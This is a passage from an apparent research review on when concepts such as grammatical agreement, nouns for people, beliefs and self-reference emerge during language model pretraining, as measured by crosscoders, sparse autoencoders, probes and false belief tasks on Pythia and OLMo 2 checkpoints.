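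The correlation also varied between features, with a standard deviation of 0.153. Since no correlation can be stronger than −1, that much variation means some features must have had correlations weaker than −0.72.

The probes' labels came from the crosscoder. A probe at step 512 had to predict when the shared feature was active, and that activation may depend almost entirely on later checkpoints. If the model at step 512 had a cruder version of the concept that was active on somewhat different text, the probe would make many errors and the concept would seem absent. Labels based on human reading or on how the sentences were constructed would avoid this circularity.

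The team ran the check on its smallest dictionary (6,144 features), so it gives little evidence about concepts that only a larger dictionary would include.

### Concepts that never get a feature

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) proved under simplified assumptions that a dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without containing any of the true features. They also tested several methods on artificial data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. At a cosine threshold of 0.95, a crosscoder with 16,000 features recovered 56% of the known features, an SAE with BatchTopK recovered 85%, and an SAE with ReLU recovered none, so the figures depend heavily on the method and settings. They show that a dictionary can miss features even when it has room for all of them, but they don't estimate how much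 a crosscoder misses in a real model.

Rare concepts may also have too few examples for the crosscoder to learn a feature for them. If a concept occurs once in every 10 million tokens, the 800 million tokens that Ge and colleagues used contain about 80 examples, and the 400 million that Bayazit and colleagues used contain about 40. Ge and colleagues trained on batches of 2,048 tokens, so the concept would appear in roughly one batch in 4,900. There is no established minimum, but a concept with 80 examples is unlikely to get its own feature when it competes with concepts that occur hundreds of thousands of times.

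The language model would train on far more examples of the concept. At the same frequency, the concept would appear in Pythia's training data about 210 times by step 1,000 and 30,000 times by the end of training.

Researchers can reduce this problem by adding relevant text to the crosscoder's training data. If the concept occurs once per 1,000 tokens in that text, 8 million tokens of it would provide 8,000 examples and make up only about 1% of the data. But the choice of text can affect the comparison. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left out chat transcripts, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20%.

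### Checks for a claimed date

Anyone claiming that a concept emerged at a particular step should:

- report the checkpoints on either side of the date, and test whether the date moves with a different presence threshold or without the earliest checkpoints;
- search the whole dictionary for earlier features that have a similar direction or are active on the same text;
- train a probe on each early checkpoint, with labels that do not come from the crosscoder, and compare it with a probe on the untrained model;
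- retrain the crosscoder with other seeds, dictionary sizes and sparsity methods, and report the range of dates;
- count the examples of the concept in the crosscoder's training data;
- add an artificial concept to the activations from a known checkpoint onwards, at a similar frequency and strength, and see whether the crosscoder dates it correctly.

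## Evidence from weights, hidden states and outputs

Crosscoders fitted to Pythia's activations indicate that most features start to form near step 1,000. If this timing reflects the model rather than the method, other measurements should roughly agree. In the closest comparison so far, He et al. (October 2026) fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights, trained linear probes on hidden states and recorded the models' answers. In Pythia, the weights reorganise at about the same time as the activations, but the hidden states contain some information before it appears in the answers.

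### A crosscoder for the readout

The team took the readout from 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. For Pythia-1B, this gives 50,304 rows, one per vocabulary token, each in 32 versions. The crosscoder has the same form as Ge and colleagues' crosscoder, but it reconstructs these rows instead of activations.

A feature represents a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. Such groups form because each training step moves the row of the correct next token towards the current hidden state and the other rows away from it. The rows of tokens that follow similar contexts therefore move in similar directions. When a hidden state points along a feature's direction, the scores of all the feature's tokens rise.

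This method needs no text, and a rare token counts as much as a common one. However, it describes only the directions the model uses to score tokens, which may be a small part of what its hidden states contain.

### One early window in Pythia

To find when the readout changed most, He and colleagues calculated six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how much the decoder norms changed and how far the decoder vectors rotated. They summed each measure over windows in which the step count roughly triples, then combined the six totals into a score that is high only when all six are high. For comparison, they shifted each measure in time by a random amount and repeated this 200 times. The shifts preserve each measure's rises and falls but disrupt any alignment in time between the measures.

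In all three Pythia models, the window that stood out most ran from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training. The probability of a score this high by chance was 0.005 for Pythia-160M and 1B, the lowest value that 200 shifts can give, and 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B. The same window stood out most in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different sizes, seeds and penalties. The result for Pythia-6.9B is the least secure. The window stood out most in only 222 of 400 new random samples of that model's features, while steps 9,000 to 28,000 stood out most in 134.

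OLMo-2-7B had its highest score between steps 9,000 and 28,000, which is 1% to 3% of its first training stage. But p was 0.12, so about one in eight of the shifted versions scored as high. The model's readout also grew gradually through most of training. There is therefore good evidence of an early, concentrated reorganisation only for Pythia.

The window in Pythia contains step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues found that activation features start to rise and change direction. The two findings are not fully independent, because both teams studied the same model family and spaced their 32 checkpoints the same way. The checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so many different events would appear to happen around then.

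The date also depends on what one measures. Measured without a dictionary, the main directions of Pythia's readout moved most just before the window, in the checkpoint interval ending at step 256 or 512. At most 2% of the dictionary's features peaked inside the window. Many features had peaked between steps 16 and 128 and were starting to decay, so the window marks the decline of early structure more than a burst of new features.

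### Early features and the first checkpoint

In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of features were strong early in training and then decayed. He and colleagues fitted a second dictionary to the same model, again with 32 checkpoints, but starting at step 256. Only 0.02% of its features followed this pattern.

When the team cut the first dictionary's curves off at step 256, 25% of its features still counted as early-decaying. The difference between the dictionaries therefore arose in the fitting, not simply because the second one does not cover the start of training. Without checkpoints near initialization, setting aside features for early structure would have improved the second dictionary's fit very little. Instead, 91% of its features were strongest at the first checkpoint and never fell below half that strength.

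The near absence of early-decaying features in OLMo-2-7B could have the same cause, since the model's first usable checkpoint is step 150. A late first checkpoint probably limits activation crosscoders in the same way. Bayazit and colleagues' three-checkpoint Pythia crosscoder starts at step 512, so it is a poor guide to how many features the model formed and lost at the very beginning of training.

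In Pythia-160M, the share of early-decaying features also varied with the dictionary settings, from 46% down to 7% as the team changed the dictionary's size and sparsity penalty. The reorganisation window stayed at the same point in training, which makes it the more trustworthy result.

### Word categories in the readout

The dictionary shows when the readout changes but not what the readout's rows come to represent. To study what they represent, the team used WordNet, a database that sorts English words into broad categories such as nouns for animals. For each of 35 categories, they trained a probe to predict from a token's row whether the token belonged to that category. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on members and on non-members, so guessing gives 50%.

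In Pythia-160M, the median score rose from 50% at step 0 to 87% at the end of training. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. In Pythia-1B, the median category became decodable at step 512. A category counted as decodable if its score stayed at or above 55%, and at least five points above its starting score, for three checkpoints in a row. This bar is low, so these steps mark only the beginning of a distinction.

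To check whether the probes relied on something simpler than meaning, such as how common or how long a word is, the team compared the categories with random sets of tokens matched for such properties. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories scored higher than nearly all of the random sets. Spelling variants could also have inflated the scores, because a probe trained on "dog" will easily recognise "Dog". Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the train-test split lowered the final median to 84% but did not change the early rise.

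One WordNet category covers nouns for people, so Pythia-160M's readout distinguishes these words from others by step 1,000. A model can learn this distinction from where the words occur, without representing anything about what people believe or want.

### Splitting a change in score

When a token's score changes between two checkpoints, the cause may lie in the hidden state, the readout or both. Writing h for the hidden state, w for the token's readout row and Δ for a change, He and colleagues split the change in score into three terms:

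Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

Suppose the hidden state h and the readout w are single numbers, and their product is the score. If h rises from 2 to 3 and w rises from 3 to 5, the score rises by 9, from 6 to 15. The change in the hidden state accounts for 3 of this increase, the change in the readout for 4, and their interaction for the remaining 2. Someone who sees only the scores cannot recover these parts.

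A readout swap isolates the middle term by keeping the hidden state fixed and using another checkpoint's readout. On Pythia-1B's hidden state at step 1,000, such a swap changed the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" from "is" to "are". Across all 320 prompts of this kind, the step-1,000 readout chose the correct verb 80% of the time, and the final checkpoint's readout did so 92.5% of the time.

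That gain depends on exactly how the rows of the final readout sit relative to the early hidden states. Rotating the whole readout to line up as closely as possible with the step-1,000 readout lowered accuracy to 56.6%, even though rotation leaves the relations among the rows unchanged. The swap alone is therefore weak evidence that the model already "knew" the answer.

### Information that the answers do not show

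Linear probes give stronger evidence because they don't pass through any readout. The 320 prompts combine 20 nouns, in singular and plural, with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". The noun in the phrase is always singular, so the last word gives no clue to whether the subject is singular or plural. He and colleagues also tested each probe on nouns it had not seen in training, so it could not succeed by memorising that "keys" is plural. A control probe that received only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance.

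At step 512, when Pythia-6.9B had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a probe on the final hidden state identified the subject's number 93% of the time. The model itself chose the right verb 50% of the time, which is chance. By step 2,000, both figures were 100%. Pythia-1B showed a similar gap at step 512, with 97% for the probe and 50% for the model.

These prompts also remove a doubt about the earlier probe results from Wang and colleagues, where the last word before the verb was often enough to predict the answer. A probe can succeed at the end of "The keys to the cabinet" only if the model has already carried information about "keys" forward to that point.

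A slow readout can't fully explain the gap. The team applied readouts from other checkpoints to the step-512 hidden states of Pythia-6.9B, and even the best intermediate one got only 49% right. The hidden states contained the information, but in a direction that none of these readouts used to separate "is" from "are". The hidden states probably had to change before the model could answer correctly.

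On ordinary text, the readout lags behind the hidden states, but even at step 256 the lag was small for English, which makes up most of Pythia's training data. For hidden states from step 256 of Pythia-1B, replacing the readout with the one from step 1,000 reduced the average loss by 1.50 on Wikipedia text in nine languages. Only 2.3% of that text was English, and on the English part the same swap increased the loss by 0.73. The best readout for English came from step 512 and reduced the loss by 0.05.

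The length of the lead on agreement is also uncertain. In both models, the answers had begun to improve by the next checkpoint, step 1,000, so the lead appears at only one checkpoint. It could be much shorter than the 1 billion tokens between the two checkpoints.

Not every task shows probe accuracy improving before the model's answers. In sentences that require "herself" or "himself", the two improved together. On indirect object identification, the probe already scored about 93% on the untrained model, so its early success does not show that the model had learned anything. In some cases, a gap between the probe and the model's answers remains after training. After prompts like "The author that admires the senators", a probe on the fully trained Pythia-6.9B identifies the subject's number every time, but the model chooses the right verb only 75% of the time.

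*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar order on eight tasks, including addition, multiplication and sorting. At every model size, probes could extract the correct output at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. The paper notes that a probe is a trained classifier, so part of its success may come from its own training.

### Changing only the readout's learning rate

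If outputs depend on how fast the readout develops, changing the readout's learning rate should move the dates. He and colleagues tested this by training models with 31 million weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the same order and from the same starting weights. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate or four times it.

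| Readout learning rate | Median peak of readout features | Fastest change in decoder norms |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Step 128 | Step 2,048 |
| Normal | Step 64 | Step 1,024 |
| Four times | Step 32 | Step 512 |

The team also compared a probe with the model's answers on a simple property, how common the next token is. The early gap between them was largest with the slow readout, where it closed by step 2,048, compared with step 1,024 in the other runs. At step 128, the fast run's loss was 1.20 lower than the normal run's, but the final losses of all the runs were within 0.06 of one another.

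A fourth run kept the normal learning rate but halved the warmup from 1,430 to 715 steps, and the two dates in the table stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the end of Pythia's warmup caused the readout to reorganise when it did, but it does not show whether the same is true of features in the middle layers.

These experiments show that a setting that barely affects the final loss can shift early dates by a factor of two or more. But each setting had only one run, and the readout held about 42% of the weights in these small models, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B. A faster readout also changes how the hidden states develop, so these runs isolate the readout's effect less cleanly than a swap does.

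### Where the loss pushes

Wang and colleagues looked for a still earlier sign of learning in the gradient of the loss, which indicates which changes to a hidden state would most affect the prediction. Their measure, Concept Energy, starts from the share of the squared gradient that lies along a concept's probe directions. Pythia-410M's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, so a random direction would have a 1/1,024 share on average. A direction with a 1/128 share has eight times as much and scores log₂ 8 = 3. They then subtract the score of a control probe trained on random labels.

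The analysis covered 12 properties, including part of speech and broad noun meanings. For 11 of them in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B, Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement. For subject-verb agreement, the first peak also came before the improvement in the model's choices. Some properties had several peaks, which suggests that training continued to act on them after a probe could find them.

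The early peaks may be unreliable because the directions come from a probe trained at the same checkpoint. Until the probe works well, its directions are only a rough guide to where the concept is.

### Applying a final SAE to earlier checkpoints

Training an SAE on the last checkpoint and applying it to earlier ones is a way to track features with less compute. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) did this for 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They used one hidden state from each of about 26,000 exam questions in subjects such as physics, law and history. The SAE had 512 features and kept only the strongest one for each question.

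Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000, fell by 32 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps. It passed 99% by the end. Concepts from history, biology, chemistry and business were absent until about step 10,000, while a few from physics, mathematics and law were active from the first steps.

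These dates are much later than the ones from crosscoders, and the method can explain much of the difference. An SAE from the final checkpoint detects a concept in an earlier checkpoint only if its direction was already similar to the final one, and Pythia's features keep rotating throughout training. He et al. found that an SAE from the final checkpoint reconstructed the readout of early Pythia-160M checkpoints badly. The method also keeps only the strongest feature for each question. Some feature has to be strongest even in an untrained model, so a few active concepts at the start are weak evidence of learning. If early hidden states all point in similar directions, the same few features will be strongest on most questions and the rest will appear absent.

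The study's results on model size have a similar weakness. In fully trained models, fewer than 5% of the concepts were active at 160 million weights, compared with about 95% at 410 million. To compare models, the team rotated each one's hidden states to match those of Pythia-12B. The distances between questions matched poorly for the smallest models and sharply better from 410 million weights, so the jump in active concepts may partly reflect better alignment. The WordNet probes also found all 35 categories in Pythia-160M.

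Features from SAEs trained on layers 10 and 15 of Pythia-12B were active mainly near those layers. Features from the earliest layers faded in the middle layers and partly returned in the final ones. A crosscoder trained on one middle layer could therefore miss a concept, or place its emergence at a different checkpoint than a crosscoder trained on another layer would.

### Features that change identity

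*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds sparse features into the model itself instead of using a separate dictionary. The model learns to match images with captions and is not a language model. Its last layer has 55,296 features, of which about 0.5% are active on a typical input. The team examined the words and images that activated each feature most strongly after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training.

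Some features came to represent something quite different. One first represented "goatee", then the actor Ryan Gosling, then the footballer David Beckham. Another was first active on red fruits and random creatures, then on rose hips, and finally on the dog rose, which bears them. The team does not report how common these changes were, and five checkpoints are too few to show whether they were abrupt.

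The examples show that a unit can persist while the concept it represents changes. If a researcher looked only at the strength of the Beckham feature, the concept would seem to date from the start of training. An activation crosscoder partly avoids this mistake because its features share their activations across checkpoints. It would tend to record "goatee" and "David Beckham" as two features, one fading as the other rises. This would date the Beckham concept more accurately, but it would hide the fact that the same part of the model had represented both.

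### The dates for subject-verb agreement

Agreement is the only concept that researchers have dated in Pythia with all of these methods.

| Measure | Model | At step 512 (1.1 billion tokens) | At step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final hidden state (He and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B | 93% | 100% |
| Model's choice on the same prompts (He and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B | 50% | 100% |
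| Most emergent features, middle layer (Ge and colleagues) | Pythia-160M | Nearly absent | Rising, from about step 1,000 |
| Model's choice on BLiMP sentences (Bayazit and colleagues) | Pythia-1B | Still improving | Over 90% |

All four measures change within the first 1.5% of training. The gap between the first two rows is the most informative because both use the same model and prompts.

The gap in timing between the probe and the crosscoder features may not be real. With checkpoints this far apart, the features could have started to form just after the probe succeeded. The features also come from a model with about a fortieth as many weights as the probed model, and smaller models may learn agreement later. Finally, the crosscoder describes layer 6 of 12, while the probe reads the last hidden state.

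A crosscoder would also tend to register a concept later than a probe, even on the same layer. A probe is trained with labels and can use any direction that separates singular from plural subjects, however weak the signal. A crosscoder has to find that direction without labels, and its sparsity penalty discourages features that do little to reduce reconstruction error. If the model spreads a concept over several features, a probe could also decode it easily while each feature is still weak.

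Accuracy comes last in the table partly because 90% is a demanding threshold and BLiMP includes harder sentences than the prompts in the first two rows. A fair comparison would apply a probe, a crosscoder and a behavioural test to the same sentences in one model, with several checkpoints between steps 256 and 2,000. Pythia has only two checkpoints in that range, at steps 512 and 1,000, so the comparison would require a new training run.

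## When concepts of people and their beliefs appear

Crosscoder studies offer direct evidence about when models learn words for people, such as "woman", and a little about when they learn social roles, such as being a boss. They offer almost none about traits, such as being dishonest, or about representations of what a particular person believes or wants. The evidence on those comes from behavioural tests, probes and interventions. We can infer little about when a model forms concepts of people from when it learns subject-verb agreement.

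### Nouns for people

The most detailed crosscoder evidence comes from Bayazit and colleagues, who use RelIE values to show when a feature influences verb choice. In their crosscoder for Pythia-1B at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the features for "people" (RelIE 0.53) and "men" (0.56) influenced verb choice about equally at both checkpoints. The features for "man" (0.71) and "woman" (0.83) influenced it mainly at 1 billion tokens.

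These early features seem to respond to words more than to people. One "man" feature is also active on "manned aircraft", and another is active on "man" at the start of words such as "manhood" and "Manhattan". Since untrained models also have single-token features, the "people" feature at 128 million tokens is only weak evidence that the model has a concept of people.

The feature for plural nouns for people, which matters most at 4 billion tokens, looks more general. Words such as "students" and "bloggers" have little spelling in common, so the model has probably grouped them by the contexts they occur in. In the crosscoder for 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature for regular and irregular plural nouns that name groups of people mattered at both checkpoints (0.37). This is reasonable evidence that Pythia-1B groups nouns for people within the first 1.5% of training.

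### Social roles

A few features cover roles. One in Pythia-1B activates on plural nouns for art-related professions and already mattered at 1 billion tokens. In BLOOM-1B, a feature for occupations such as researcher, engineer and journalist mattered at both 6 and 55 billion tokens. The multilingual "boss" feature already mattered at 6 billion tokens, the first checkpoint in its crosscoder, so it could have formed at any time before that.

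A BLOOM feature for verbs meaning to like, love or appreciate is the closest thing to a mental state in these lists. It had influence at 6 billion tokens but not at 550 million, and a similar feature had lost influence by 55 billion. Nobody has tested whether it represents what a character likes or only marks a class of verbs.

The team examined only the features with the largest effects on subject-verb agreement, so these features do not represent social concepts in general. The same dictionary could contain a feature for dishonesty that was left out because it would not help the model choose between "is" and "are", but nouns for people are common subjects in the test sentences. The crosscoders are public, so other researchers could search them for features that the grammar task did not reveal.

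### Emotions across checkpoints

No published crosscoder or SAE study of pretraining checkpoints appears to examine emotion, belief, intention or deception. The closest study of emotion, *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), looked for a single direction for each of six emotions, then tested whether adding each direction to a checkpoint's activations steered the text towards the corresponding emotion.

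Anger and fear became steerable at earlier checkpoints than surprise, disgust and sadness, which also gave weaker control. But even the anger direction looked like noise until 48% of the way through pretraining. These results show when a single direction could control the tone of the output. A model might identify a character as angry well before then, or represent anger in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

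### The false belief task

Most research on beliefs uses the false belief task. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) describe an early version in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy, Maxi, whose chocolate is in a blue cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. The children had to indicate where Maxi would look for it. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds chose the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds.

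Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave a similar task to checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2. They used 192 passages built from 12 stories. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Each story has 16 versions, which vary in three ways:

- David either watches Marta move the wine (true belief) or is away at the time (false belief).
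- The last sentence is either explicit about his belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or implicit ("David goes to get the wine from the").
- The order in which the passage mentions the two locations changes, so a model can't succeed by always picking the first or last one.

For each passage, the team compared the probabilities of the two locations:

log₂(p(start) / p(end))

Here the start is the garage and the end is the fridge. If the model gives "garage" a probability of 0.20 and "fridge" 0.05, the result is 2. The result should be positive when David missed the move and negative when he saw it. A model that always prefers the same location scores 50%.

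### Pythia fails and larger OLMo 2 models improve late

All four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, stayed at chance throughout training. Pythia-12B's accuracy, averaged over its checkpoints, was 34% on false belief passages and 64% on true belief passages. It therefore preferred the end location about equally often whether the character had missed the move (66%) or seen it (64%).

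OLMo 2 1B did little better, even after 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B models improved, late in the main stage of pretraining, which lasted 3.9 trillion tokens for the 7B and 5 trillion for the 13B. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both enough weights and enough text. That fits the results, but Pythia and OLMo 2 also learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of text.

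Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the same 192 passages and the BLiMP benchmark to compare when models learn to track false beliefs with when they learn grammar. OLMo 2 7B passed 80% accuracy on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens but took at least 300 billion to perform above chance on the false belief task. The paper's main text gives different figures, 0.05% and 12.5% of training, and describes the difference as 25-fold when it would be 250-fold. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the order, since both sets of figures put grammar first.

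The larger Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens. If they develop on a similar schedule, their training may have stopped just before any ability would have appeared.

The 7B model's false belief performance also fluctuated and later worsened, while its grammar scores held steady. The 300-billion-token mark is therefore a doubtful date for emergence if emergence requires lasting presence.

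### Accuracy hides a preference for one location

A model can score well on false belief passages by preferring the start location regardless of what the character saw, so accuracy on those passages alone is misleading. The accuracies Kouwenhoven and colleagues report for the last pretraining checkpoint can be used to calculate how often each model preferred the start location. Each percentage is based on 48 passages.

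| OLMo 2 model | Last sentence | Start preferred, character missed the move | Start preferred, character saw the move | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | "thinks" | 29% | 25% | 4 |
| 1B | "goes to get" | 25% | 23% | 2 |
| 7B | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| 7B | "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 13B | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| 13B | "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 32B | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 |
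| 32B | "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 |

A model that tracked beliefs perfectly would have a difference of 100 points. After "thinks", the 13B model preferred the starting location for 94% of the false belief passages, but also for 81% of the passages in which the character had watched the move. That difference of 13 points is weak evidence that it reasons about false beliefs. The implicit passages are better evidence, because the model's preference there depended much more on what the character knew, even though its accuracy on false beliefs was only 54%.

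The same distinction matters for a sudden change that Rivière and colleagues found near the end of the 13B model's pretraining. Accuracy dropped on explicit true belief passages as it jumped on implicit false belief passages. In both cases, the model had started to prefer the start location more often. A general shift towards that location would produce both changes without any new understanding of belief.

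The log-odds also shifted suddenly, so the jump does not come only from scoring answers as right or wrong. However, the sampled checkpoints are spaced logarithmically, so they are far apart late in training. Near the end of a 5-trillion-token run, even a 10% step between checkpoints is about 450 billion tokens. The change could have been gradual within such an interval.

### The influence of "thinks"

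The verb "thinks" pushes models towards the start location, possibly because of how people ordinarily use the word. A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would usually say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", so "Alex thinks" suggests that Bo may not have gone. A model could learn from many such sentences that "thinks" often introduces a mistaken belief, and then apply this pattern even when the character saw everything.

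Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this by intervening in OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a version further trained to follow instructions. They subtracted its activations on implicit passages from those on matching explicit ones to get a "think vector". Adding this vector to implicit passages improved accuracy on false beliefs and reduced it on true beliefs, as expected under this explanation. They computed each story's vector from the other 11 stories, so it could not contain that story's answer. The effect was strongest in layers 10 to 12.

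People show the same bias, so its presence does not rule out reasoning about beliefs. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compared 41 models with 613 human participants on the same passages in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. The effect of "thinks" on people fell near the middle of the range for models, but what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model, and only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to it. The best models reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average model scored 56.4%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights.

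The OLMo 2 13B base model was among the best in that study, although its average in the table above is only 64%. Trott and colleagues used the released model, which had gone through a further training stage, and calculated the probabilities of longer words differently. The two results differ by ten points on the same passages, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between models.

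### Tracking the scene comes first

To know where David will look, a reader must track where the wine was and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested this with 768 further passages that ended in factual prompts, such as "At the end of the story, the wine was in the". OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on where the object started, where it ended and who moved it generally rose earlier than its accuracy on false beliefs, and reached a higher level.

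One would expect this order if belief tracking builds on a representation of the scene. But the model never learned to identify who first placed the object. It was biased toward the character who moved it later, and this bias persisted through pretraining. The two characters' beliefs differ because of who did what, so a model with a coherent representation of the story should answer this question correctly.

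The team also asked where the character who moved the object would look. Marta moved the wine herself, so the correct answer is always the fridge. But the fully pretrained 13B model favoured the garage after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". It also leaned towards the garage when David had missed the move, as if it had partly mixed up the two characters' beliefs. Of the other models tested, only the tiny Pythia-14M made the same error after "thinks".

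Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for the exact passages and found none, so the model is unlikely to have seen them. But stories in this format are common, and a model might learn that phrases like "while David is gone" go with the old location. If a model is sensitive to what a character saw, that is therefore evidence that it has learned a useful distinction in the text, but weaker evidence that it has a general concept of belief.

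### Belief probes

Probes can test whether a model's hidden states carry information about beliefs that its answers do not show. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the outputs of attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could separately decode what the main character believed and what was true in the story. Steering activations along the probes' directions changed performance on belief tasks, so this information could influence the model's answers.

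Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, added control tasks and concluded that models' representations of other people's beliefs are not just by-products of spurious correlations. Larger models and fine-tuned models represented these beliefs better. The representations were also sensitive to changes in the prompt that should not matter, while representations of the true state of the story were more stable. A probe trained on one wording could therefore miss a belief at an early checkpoint because of the wording alone.

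### How a finished model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how three instruction-tuned models with 14 to 405 billion weights answer questions about beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model takes these steps:

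1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the coffee.
3. When the question arrives, it copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the last token. Attention matches them with the stored ones and retrieves the mark "second drink".
4. It uses that mark to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

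The team calls each retrieval a lookback. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model uses another lookback to add the observed character's actions to the observer's beliefs.

The evidence comes from copying activations between stories. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the original story's answer was "coffee" and the second story's was "tea". Copying the last token's activations from layers 34 to 52 of the second story into the original changed the answer to "beer", which was correct in neither story. The copied activations must have contained the mark "first drink" rather than a particular word. From layer 56 onwards, copying the activations produced "tea". The effects were consistent over 80 pairs of stories, which is strong evidence for the mechanism in stories this simple.

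In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found a related division in smaller models. They gave the models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The same small set of directions holds the colour, whether believed or real. Other directions, active where the question is asked, determine which colour the model gives as its answer. Changing the colour directions altered answers about reality as strongly as answers about belief.

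These findings suggest that a crosscoder might not contain an obvious belief feature even if the model tracks beliefs well. It could instead contain features for "second character" or "second drink", which the model also uses for tasks unrelated to minds. A feature for selecting Anna's view might be most active on phrases such as "Anna thinks". A researcher reading its top passages could easily label it as a feature for the word "thinks", and would need to intervene on the feature to tell the difference.

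The date assigned to a concept could also depend heavily on the test. Steele and colleagues found the selecting directions in OLMo 2 7B, the same model that preferred the start location in only 4% of implicit false belief passages. The model can distinguish a stated belief from reality, but it doesn't reliably infer an unstated one.

### The wrong models for the question

The crosscoder studies have mostly used Pythia, which never passes the false belief task. The other models that Bayazit and colleagues studied have only about a billion weights and are unlikely to do better, since OLMo 2 1B also fails. Researchers can use a crosscoder to find when these models learn nouns for people, but not to study successful belief tracking, which the models probably can't do.

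OLMo 2 7B and 13B show some of the ability to handle beliefs, but they lack most of the checkpoints from the earliest stages of training. A single crosscoder therefore can't follow the same model from learning its first nouns for people to handling beliefs later. Bayazit and colleagues chose the first OLMo over OLMo 2 because its checkpoints are more frequent.

The missing early checkpoints matter less for studying beliefs alone, because the behaviour appears only after hundreds of billions of tokens. Researchers could fit a crosscoder to 32 later checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. This model has the same width as Pythia-6.9B, so with the same dictionary size, the crosscoder would be no larger than the existing one for Pythia-6.9B. Researchers could start with layers 10 to 12, where the think vector had the most effect. The crosscoder's training text would need many stories in which characters hold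 different beliefs, with and without the word "thinks". They would also have to test candidate features by changing them and measuring whether the model's answers follow what each character saw.

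## When concepts of the model itself appear

Pretraining text often contains the word "I" and descriptions of AI systems, but almost none of it refers to the model being trained. A model could learn both the pronoun and the idea of an AI long before it connects either with itself, if it ever does. No published crosscoder study of pretraining checkpoints appears to have looked for that connection. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a finished base model with its fine-tuned versions.

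### Four concepts that are easy to confuse

Each concept below needs its own comparison, in which only the property of interest changes.

| Concept | Inputs to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The pronoun "I" | "I was tired" and "She was tired" in a novel | The rest of the sentence |
| AI systems in general | A report about a chatbot and one about a call-centre worker | The events |
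| "This text is mine" or "this text is about me" | A message in the model's own turn and in the user's turn | The words of the message |
| The present situation, such as a test | A task that comes from a user and one that comes from an evaluator | The task |

A feature for one of these concepts is not evidence for the others. In a novel, for example, "I" refers to the narrator. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used SAEs to study the chat version of Gemma 3 4B when it answered normally, played a character or wrote a story. They found a few features that, when amplified, brought out the chatbot's own manner or made a character admit to being an AI. The features in layers 17 and 22 were inactive in stories, even though their characters also say "I", but those in layer 9 were about as active in stories as in normal answers.

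A feature for AI can likewise represent AI in general rather than the model itself. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that asking Claude 3 Sonnet "How do you feel?" activated one feature for AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, and another for statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions. Both are common themes in writing about AI, and the paper warns that these activations do not show that the model is self-aware.

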